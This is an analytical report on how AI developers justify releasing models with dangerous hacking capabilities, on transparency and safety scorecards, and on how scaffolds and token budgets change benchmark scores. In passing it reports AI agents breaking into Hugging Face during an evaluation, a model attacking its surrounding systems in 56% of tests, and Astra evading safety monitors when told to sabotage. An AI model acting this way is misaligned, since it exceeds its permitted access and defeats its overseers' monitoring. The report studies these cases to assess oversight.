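Economic theory suggests that a developer will describe the same model differently to customers, regulators and rivals, but a company that releases a model it has called dangerous has to justify the decision to all of them at once. Developers mostly use four arguments: society can only learn about AI by using it, defenders need dangerous capabilities before attackers get them, rivals will release something similar anyway, and a company must stay at the frontier to influence how safe AI becomes. These statements show what developers are willing to defend in public, but readers usually have to infer why they acted.

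### Learning through gradual release

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer sums up OpenAI's philosophy as putting things into the world, seeing what happens and reacting to the evidence instead of theorizing. Brockman did not dispute this. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reasons in a similar way, pointing out that it has strengthened its protections against hacking with every launch since February 2026, when it released its first model rated High in cybersecurity. The argument has four premises:

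1. Tests before release miss important problems.
2. Ordinary use brings those problems to light.
3. Each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, so the problems are small enough to fix.
4. The company fixes them before releasing something stronger.

The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 supports the first two reasons. OpenAI had paid about 200 people to try it, and Brockman recalled that the company saw few signs that the public would want it. Demand then broke every system the company had, including the login page. OpenAI had a stronger model, GPT-4, but held it back until March 2023, partly so that it could test its servers with the weaker one.

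A broken login page is easy to repair, but the premise about small steps is much harder to defend for a model like Astra. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, defines Critical capabilities by the risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent. If that is right, experience with High models is a poor guide to what attackers will do with a Critical one. Companies can also learn from failures without releasing anything. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI cited it as one reason for its new urgency about monitoring and containment.

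Anthropic has proposed a more cautious kind of gradual release. When it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it planned to try its new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model first. That limits the damage if the safeguards fail, but safeguards that work on a weaker model may not work on a stronger one.

### Giving defenders a head start

In its August notice about Astra, OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. Brockman calls the time available for this "The Defender's Window". The argument assumes that attackers will soon get similar capabilities from somewhere, that defenders can use those capabilities to repair software, and that the repairs will reach users before attackers catch up.

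There is good evidence that defenders can find and repair flaws this way. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. But the paper's analysis supports giving defenders early access rather than releasing a model to everyone at once.

In one model, security is a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), and can also find the flaw by working backwards from a released patch. Each side attempts one step per round, and the AI model it uses determines its chance of success.

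Suppose every step succeeds a quarter of the time, except shipping, which always works. On average, the attacker has an exploit after 8 rounds and the defender ships a patch after 13. If both sides get a perfect model, the attacker needs 2 rounds and the defender 4. The attacker is still ready first, and users install patches no faster than before. If only the defender gets the perfect model, the patch ships after 4 rounds, while the attacker still needs 8 on average.

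In the full model, Landolt and colleagues find that giving attackers and defenders the same improvement doesn't help defenders and can hurt them, while giving defenders a head start helps. They estimated the capabilities of real AI models by polling a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. They also assume that attackers stay a generation behind during the head start. That assumption would fail if a partner leaked its access or a rival released a similar model.

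Giving some defenders a head start leaves others waiting. Brockman complained that when companies restrict access heavily, "there's time that defenders lost". A large bank may get early access while a hospital that uses some of the same software does not. The hospital benefits from patches to the shared software but can't use the model to search its own network for flaws. The defenders' argument therefore supports widening access among trusted users, and supports general release only when attackers have caught up.

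### Rivals will release it anyway

Anthropic warned in April that capabilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, possibly to developers who were not committed to deploying them safely. OpenAI has a rule based on a similar expectation. The reasoning is that if a rival offers a comparable model with weaker safeguards, attackers will use that one, so relaxing the safeguards on OpenAI's model adds little harm.

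Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers less cautious rivals. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has created a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". The change applies only to that area, so a rival's hacking model with weak safeguards would not excuse weaker protection against biological weapons. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support the claim that they are more protective.

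The clause covers rivals that "develop or release" such a system, so a model that a competitor uses only in-house could trigger it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, refers to a developer that "releases" one. Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

The conditions stop OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but its minimum still depends on how careful that developer is. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10, one rival's rate 7 and another's rate 3. If the rival at 3 triggered the clause, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than that rival. If the company at 7 had the same clause, it could also drop to 4. Each could truthfully report that its own change added little risk, although the two changes together might add a lot.

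Under another passage in the framework, which has fewer conditions, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' dangerous models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore approve a release partly because similar models were already available, without formally loosening its requirements or making the special acknowledgement. Its general disclosure promise would still require it to give its reasons for a major deployment.

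The argument that rivals will release similar systems anyway also conflicts with the argument that defenders benefit from early access. If a few months of early access are valuable to defenders, then delaying general release by a few months is valuable too, even if a rival eventually catches up. The argument about rivals works only if a rival would release at about the same time, and a company rarely knows a competitor's schedule.

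OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, could limit how far OpenAI uses the clause. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless added safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. The framework's top hacking tier has the same definition as Critical, so if OpenAI weakened its protections for a Critical model in response to a rival, it would still have to justify the remaining risk under the framework, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

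### Staying at the frontier

Developers also argue that they can do more for safety by leading the field than by staying out of it. Their reasoning is roughly that companies with the best models have the most influence over industry practice and governments, that building those models takes a great deal of money, and that releasing products brings in that money. The argument holds only if the good they do with their influence outweighs the harm their releases cause, a premise companies seldom state.

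Brockman described OpenAI's purpose as helping the technology go in "even a slightly more positive direction" than it would without the company. Anthropic made a similar argument about countries in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos. The company argued that the new hacking capabilities were another reason why the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

Any developer that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals can use this argument, and it sets no limit on the risks worth taking to stay ahead. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally has the same problem. The argument also doesn't show that a company must release any particular model. Anthropic recruited some of the world's largest technology firms to a security project, and discussed Mythos with US officials, without putting the model on general sale. It needed revenue to build Mythos, but that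 revenue came from other models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.
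- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
- Several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, could be combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic reported that, without human steering, the model had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities the company described in detail. For many unpatched flaws, it published cryptographic hashes of the details. Readers can't work out a flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, they can use the hash to check that the details match what it wrote in April. Anthropic also published a system card and benchmark results, including the highest scores of any model on various coding tasks.

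Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

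OpenAI favoured wider access. According to Ding, it had run a "trusted access" programme since February that gave vetted defenders fuller use of its models' hacking abilities, and it expanded the programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, but it might have expanded the existing programme anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in an interview with Core Memory.

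Anthropic widened access to its models in October 2026 by introducing three tiers for security professionals, with fewer automatic blocks on hacking work. The tiers included a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

### A warning or an advertisement

Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor and had an obvious interest in playing down its announcement. Others took the warning at face value, including Willison (2026), an independent software developer who supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The documented facts are consistent with both interpretations.

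| What Anthropic did | If the warning was sincere | If it was advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the model off general sale | It gave up revenue to prevent misuse | Scarcity made the model more desirable |
| Offered up to $100 million in credits | It paid for defensive work | Free trials attract large customers, and the computing may cost less than the list price |
| Set a price for later use | Running a large model is expensive | It was launching a premium product |
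| Published coding scores with the warning | Readers needed evidence of a real advance | Coding scores appeal to customers who have no interest in security |
| Described fixed flaws and published hashes of others | Outsiders could check its claims | Verifiable feats are the best publicity |

Outside evidence supports the substance of the warning. Besides Mozilla's 271 fixes, Landolt and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network break-in from start to finish. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but it doesn't establish the company's motive, because an accurate warning can also be good advertising.

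Internal records would be better evidence. Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction would be much more credible if security staff recommended it before anyone had planned the publicity, and if managers expected to lose sales. It would also help to know whether Anthropic had enough computing power to offer Mythos to everyone. If it didn't, it lost few sales by restricting access. Outsiders can also check whether Anthropic gives equal prominence to dangerous capabilities with few legitimate buyers, such as help with biological weapons, and whether it loosens access when its safeguards improve or when a rival releases something similar. The October expansion alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

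The two motives could easily have coexisted. In Ding's model, the same warning can protect defenders and reveal a company's progress, whatever the company intends. The same charge could be made against OpenAI five months later, when it announced that Astra's full hacking abilities were too dangerous to give everyone. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) called this the first time any model had posed a "critical" risk, a rating that comes from OpenAI's own scale and flatters the company.

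### Releasing a model rated Critical

OpenAI's case for releasing Astra depended more on a claim about safeguards than on the four arguments. Its framework permits the release of even a Critical model, but OpenAI must first "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI argued that it had done so both for attacks directed by malicious users and for attacks the model might carry out without authorization. It did not mention the clause about rivals.

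To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. In a set of tests using jailbreaks to request hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with accounts it considered risky. It planned to extend the advanced hacking functions from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

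OpenAI relied on better training and on monitors to guard against unauthorized action. It tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and that can stop suspicious work.

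The refusal rate is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got past this layer. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance could be much lower, since attempts resemble one another and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that screen for misuse. The refusal rate alone can't show that the risk is acceptable, and OpenAI published no figure for the risk that remained.

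The evidence on unauthorized action is also less reassuring than the comparison of 56% with zero suggests. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI was therefore relying on monitoring as a second line of defence just as monitoring became less dependable. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing this weakness on launch day, when it was trying to attract customers.

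It is less clear that OpenAI followed its plan for reaching this point. In its 2025 framework, the company expected to update the document again before any of its models became Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critical forum post from 2025, noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after it had warned that Astra might be Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* and the launch-day overview both justify the release under the Preparedness Framework, and neither mentions a new version. OpenAI appears to have released its first Critical model under rules it had expected to update beforehand.

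OpenAI accepted delays to Astra's development. Its new monitoring also increased the computing power required by about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The safeguards could also interrupt legitimate customers, even on work unrelated to security. A company interested only in publicity would probably have avoided these burdens, so they are evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, though not that it reduced the danger enough.

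### What investors and customers hear

Commercial audiences heard about the same models with a different emphasis. OpenAI's launch-day safety overview listed Astra's Critical hacking ability first. Brockman suggested to Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, that the headline improvement was Astra's ability to operate a computer, and called OpenAI "possibly the most scalable business ever". Brockman also discussed alignment and security at length, so the difference did not amount to concealment.

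Amazon's cloud business began offering Mythos Preview to selected customers on the day Anthropic announced it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) presents the model's ability to find flaws and show how to exploit them as a way for security teams to work faster. Anthropic's announcement described the same ability as a potential threat to economies and national security. Both descriptions are accurate, but a customer who read only AWS's would have less reason to ask about safeguards.

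Companies probably have more reason to be candid in a securities filing than in an interview or on a product page. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the material risks in its prospectus. Investors can sue if the company misstates or omits something important, and they generally don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. The usual legal protection for forward-looking statements does not cover an initial public offering. Anthropic's 2026 filing for its stock-market listing therefore carries more legal risk than its blog posts.

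However, the law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which is not always what matters to the public. A dangerous capability is material if it could lead to lawsuits, delays or lost customers. A company can often meet this requirement with a general warning that criminals might misuse its models, without saying which model can do what. Fear of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, so a warning of catastrophe in a prospectus may reveal little about the company's latest test results.

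Specific commercial facts would be more useful. If a filing showed how much Anthropic earned from restricted access to Mythos, or whether a shortage of computing power would have prevented a wider release, that would help settle whether the restriction was a sacrifice. If Anthropic attributed a delay or lost sales to a safety decision in a filing, and that turned out to be false, investors would have a legal remedy that readers of a system card usually lack.

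## Scorecards of what companies publish

Company statements are hard to compare because each company chooses what to talk about. Scorecards make comparison easier by applying the same questions to every company. They show fairly reliably what each company publishes, but are much weaker evidence of how companies behave.

### How researchers produce a score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, has graded the developers of large general-purpose models since October 2023. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Few deal with dangerous capabilities. A company gets the same credit for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out as it does for publishing the results of its risk tests.

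Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how they produced the latest edition:

1. They revised the indicators and had outside experts review them.
2. They asked 23 companies to submit a report on their flagship model, covering every indicator. Seven agreed. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six others that they considered too important to omit, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using public documents and an AI search agent.
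3. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.
4. Each company saw its draft scores and could dispute them or supply more information. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average during this stage, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

The last step corrects mistakes, but it also rewards companies for putting effort into their replies. Ten points is nearly the whole gap between Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35) in the final ranking.

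### The rise of 2024 and the fall of 2025

For the first edition, the researchers relied on public documents, and ten companies averaged 37 points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on themselves. Fourteen of the 19 companies approached did so, and the average rose to 58. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, including how much computing power they had used and how they enforced their usage policies, so much of the rise came from new disclosures and not just from a more thorough search. The gains were uneven, with AI21 Labs rising by 50 points and OpenAI by one.

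In 2025 the average score fell to just under 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the lower scores as a general decline, but noted that the criteria had changed. The set of companies had also changed, and the effect of this on the average can be calculated from the published scores.

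| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56 | 54 | −2 |

The five developers that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. This turnover accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point drop. The remaining companies' scores changed little on average, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14.

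The effect of the new questions is harder to measure. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked, and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically optimized after initial training. Others became easier, since companies had to name only their five largest data sources of each type. Separating these effects from real changes in openness would require rescoring the 2024 reports under the new rules.

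The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure is information that a company gave one year and withheld the next. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta said how many chips it used to train Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours. Its technical report on Llama 2 listed the categories of risk it considered, but it published no such report for Llama 4. Meta wrote its own submission in both years, so the change in who wrote the reports can't explain its lower score.

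The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

### What companies publish about dangerous capabilities

Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published capability test results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk test results when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, while reports of risk could invite lawsuits. Economic theory predicts roughly this pattern of disclosure for a firm with several audiences.

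Even the capability results were hard to check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap later led OpenAI to distrust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

IBM scored 95, but a very transparent company may have little to report about dangerous capabilities. IBM estimated that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build. The risk results it submitted covered subjects such as violence, explicit content and leaks of personal data. Those results earned one point, the same as Anthropic's risk results for Claude 4, a model family that includes one Anthropic released under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

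The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, concentrates more on severe risks. It covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five completed. It then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. The experts had a written description of each grade but decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

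| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026: overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 41 (as Google) | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not scored | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | 14 | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | F | F |
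| Mistral | 18 | F | F | F |

Among the companies in both scorecards, the same three lead in each. The scorecards generally agree, and DeepSeek is the main exception because it publishes its models' weights and architecture but has no safety framework and reported no dangerous-capability tests for the model the experts graded. Both scorecards rely largely on the companies' own documents, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that the leaders are careful.

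The experts credited the top three companies with documented tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests on versions of their models that rarely refuse requests. One expert found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included nothing on automated AI research. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral reported no relevant tests. Z.ai reported a score on a public hacking benchmark but did not present it as a risk assessment.

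The leaders had weaknesses too. None of them reported hiring outsiders to review the quality of its own dangerous-capability evaluations, although all three let outsiders run separate tests. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, outside testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release. OpenAI also told the institute that its staff were already using the model widely before outside testing finished. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use.

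The experts also criticized the lack of human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments comparing how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI. No company reported one for the exact model under review, but Anthropic had run two on the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6. More seriously, because the institute graded one model per company, it did not grade Anthropic's testing of Mythos, a more capable model that the company had announced two months before the evidence deadline. It instead graded the testing of Opus 4.7, whose hacking ability Anthropic had tried to reduce during training.

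### Grading frameworks and commitments

Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index had published safety frameworks. The Index's experts thought Anthropic's was the most detailed, but they complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and that the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened their promises to pause. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund judged Anthropic's rewritten framework more favorably, partly because of its Risk Reports. A framework's grade therefore depends partly on whether the grader cares more about firm promises or candid reporting.

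*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, uses a more detailed rubric. It scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a company should state the maximum risk it will accept, in terms of both the probability and the severity of harm. The company should then pair measurable warning signs with measurable safeguards, so that if a model reaches a given level of ability, its protections must reach a given strength. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment.

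The companies' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A fairer test is to compare companies with one that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks, which would score 54%. The gap is widest for governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, for example by appointing a risk officer. For risk analysis, even the combined best practices would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods.

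The rubric covers what companies say they will do, which the study warns may differ from what they do. The study's results overlap with those of the AI Safety Index because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's section on frameworks.

In another 2025 study, Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had kept their White House commitments. They covered 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined the original 15 in 2024. Wan and colleagues report that the study found the least evidence for the promise to protect model weights, and that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. Those companies may have protected their weights but kept their security arrangements private. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had disclosed how they protect their weights. The two counts cover different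 sets of companies, but some of the eight made new disclosures because of the index, so a scorecard can at least change what companies publish.

### From publication to conduct

It is much harder to show that a scorecard reveals or changes what companies do. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also struggles to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that publishes little about its practices. A good grade doesn't guarantee safe conduct either. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the same summer that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

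The graders' priorities also affect the results. The institute's indicators for information sharing include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although a company could reject that policy and still disclose everything it knows.

Companies can also tailor their reports to the scoring criteria. In 2025 the Transparency Index gave companies sample answers, and IBM followed their format almost throughout. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those whose reports were left to the Index's researchers averaged 25. Some of this gap reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that depended on something already public, such as released code or a log of changes, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. But that difference is proportionally much smaller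 than the overall gap, so much of the overall gap probably comes from taking part. This is fine if the reports contain true and useful information, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which companies are habitually most open.

Researchers would need to compare scored companies with similar unscored ones to find out whether scoring changes companies' behaviour. Bommasani and colleagues concede that explaining why companies change their disclosures is notoriously difficult, but they describe a face recognition study that came closer to such a comparison. In 2017 researchers tested three companies' systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A second test a year later found that those three had narrowed the differences considerably, while two systems from outside the original audit still had large ones. The comparison was rough, but it measured how well the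 products worked, whereas the Transparency Index measures what companies write about them.

The researchers scored IBM, Writer and Mistral for the first time in 2024 and gave them 64, 56 and 55 points, close to that year's average of 58. This is only weak evidence that being asked for a report may have mattered more than a bad score the year before, because these companies could have read the first edition of the index and prepared for the second.

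### Why large companies score in the middle

The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one.

Developers plausibly lack a reason to lead on transparency. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which need to know about a model before building it into their own products. Ordinary users are less likely to choose a chatbot for its documentation. Large developers may also lose more by being open, because details of their training data could help copyright holders sue them. Google declined to disclose its training compute, saying rivals could combine the figure with other details to work out its methods. Among the six companies scored in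 every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025, which would make sense if leading had brought them little reward.

There is less evidence that large companies work to stay off the bottom. xAI builds frontier models and still tied for last place, while Meta's score almost halved in a year. Microsoft declined to take part and received no score, which is an easier way to avoid a bad ranking than publishing more. The five Forum members might also have similar scores because they face similar lawsuits and competitors. Similar totals don't always mean similar disclosures, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70.

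The EU's AI Act may help test the explanation, because it requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues expect scores on training data to rise from 2026. If only those scores rise, that would suggest that large companies respond more to legal duties than to their ranking.

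## Experiments on how test conditions change scores

A model's test score can depend on the tools, computing budget and number of tries it is given. Researchers have measured how much these conditions matter by varying them while keeping the model and questions the same. The effects are sometimes negligible and sometimes larger than the difference between one model and its successor. A scorecard can still give a company the same credit for publishing a result whether it tested its model for an hour or a month.

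### Tools and scaffolding

A model working on a long task needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software that gives it tools and controls how much of its earlier work it can see and when it must stop. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. In the simplest, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In another, it writes a plan and then carries it out. The most elaborate divides planning, acting and checking among several agents. Five models tried every question three times with each scaffold. On the harder questions, changing only the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

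The researchers recorded their predictions in advance. They correctly expected gaps of at least ten points. They also expected the most capable models to depend least on their scaffolds, but Opus, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the elaborate ones. On the harder questions, the multi-agent scaffold beat the simplest one for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. An evaluator therefore can't assume that one good scaffold brings out every model's ability equally well.

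Developers may have an advantage in testing because they can design a scaffold around their own model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. It adds that researchers often treat a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance in a model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a smaller advantage of 2 to 4 points for companies' own set-ups in a comparison of Claude and Gemini models on programming tasks.

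Changing the scaffold can also change which model comes first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models matched across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

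Changing the scaffold does not always change scores much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. In small studies, chance variation can also look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks varied by up to four tasks depending on the scaffold, but chance alone could move a score by about two.

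Which scaffold to use depends on what the reader wants to know. A hospital buying a finished product needs the model's score in the scaffold it will use. A government that wants to know what attackers could do with the model needs results from several scaffolds, since attackers can build their own.

### Computation per question

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models improve when they can use more tokens on each task. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, using the same simple scaffold throughout. They compared scores under each test's usual token limit with scores under a much higher one.

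| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks by text command) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

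The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual limits were already high. On HealthBench, however, even a limit more than 600 times higher made almost no difference. More computation helps when a model can use it to search, check its work or try another approach, and some tests give it little opportunity to do so.

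McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at that limit. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score. For the models that were still improving, the tests established only a minimum level of ability. If a company published only the final score, readers could not tell whether a larger token budget would have raised it.

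Fixed limits can also hide progress. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models levelled off early, while those of the newer models generally kept rising as they used more tokens. A developer that gave every model the same small token budget to compare them fairly could therefore report a smaller advance than it had made. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve showing how the score rises with computation, and comparing old and new models over the same wide range.

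### Further training, safeguards and familiar questions

Developers often keep training a model after they start testing it, and the extra training can change its behaviour without changing its scores. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company that adjusts a model's personality just before release can't assume its earlier safety results still hold. Developers of open-weight models also need to test what those models can do after someone else has trained them to be more dangerous.

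Safeguards lower scores on dangerous questions because the model refuses to answer some of them. On OpenAI's biology test, Astra's score rose from 63% to 90% when refusals counted as successes, so it must have refused about 27% of the questions and got about 10% wrong. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the others, it would have scored about 86%, which is above OpenAI's 80% warning mark. This estimate is rough because the refused questions may have been harder than average. Running the same questions on a version without safeguards would measure the score directly.

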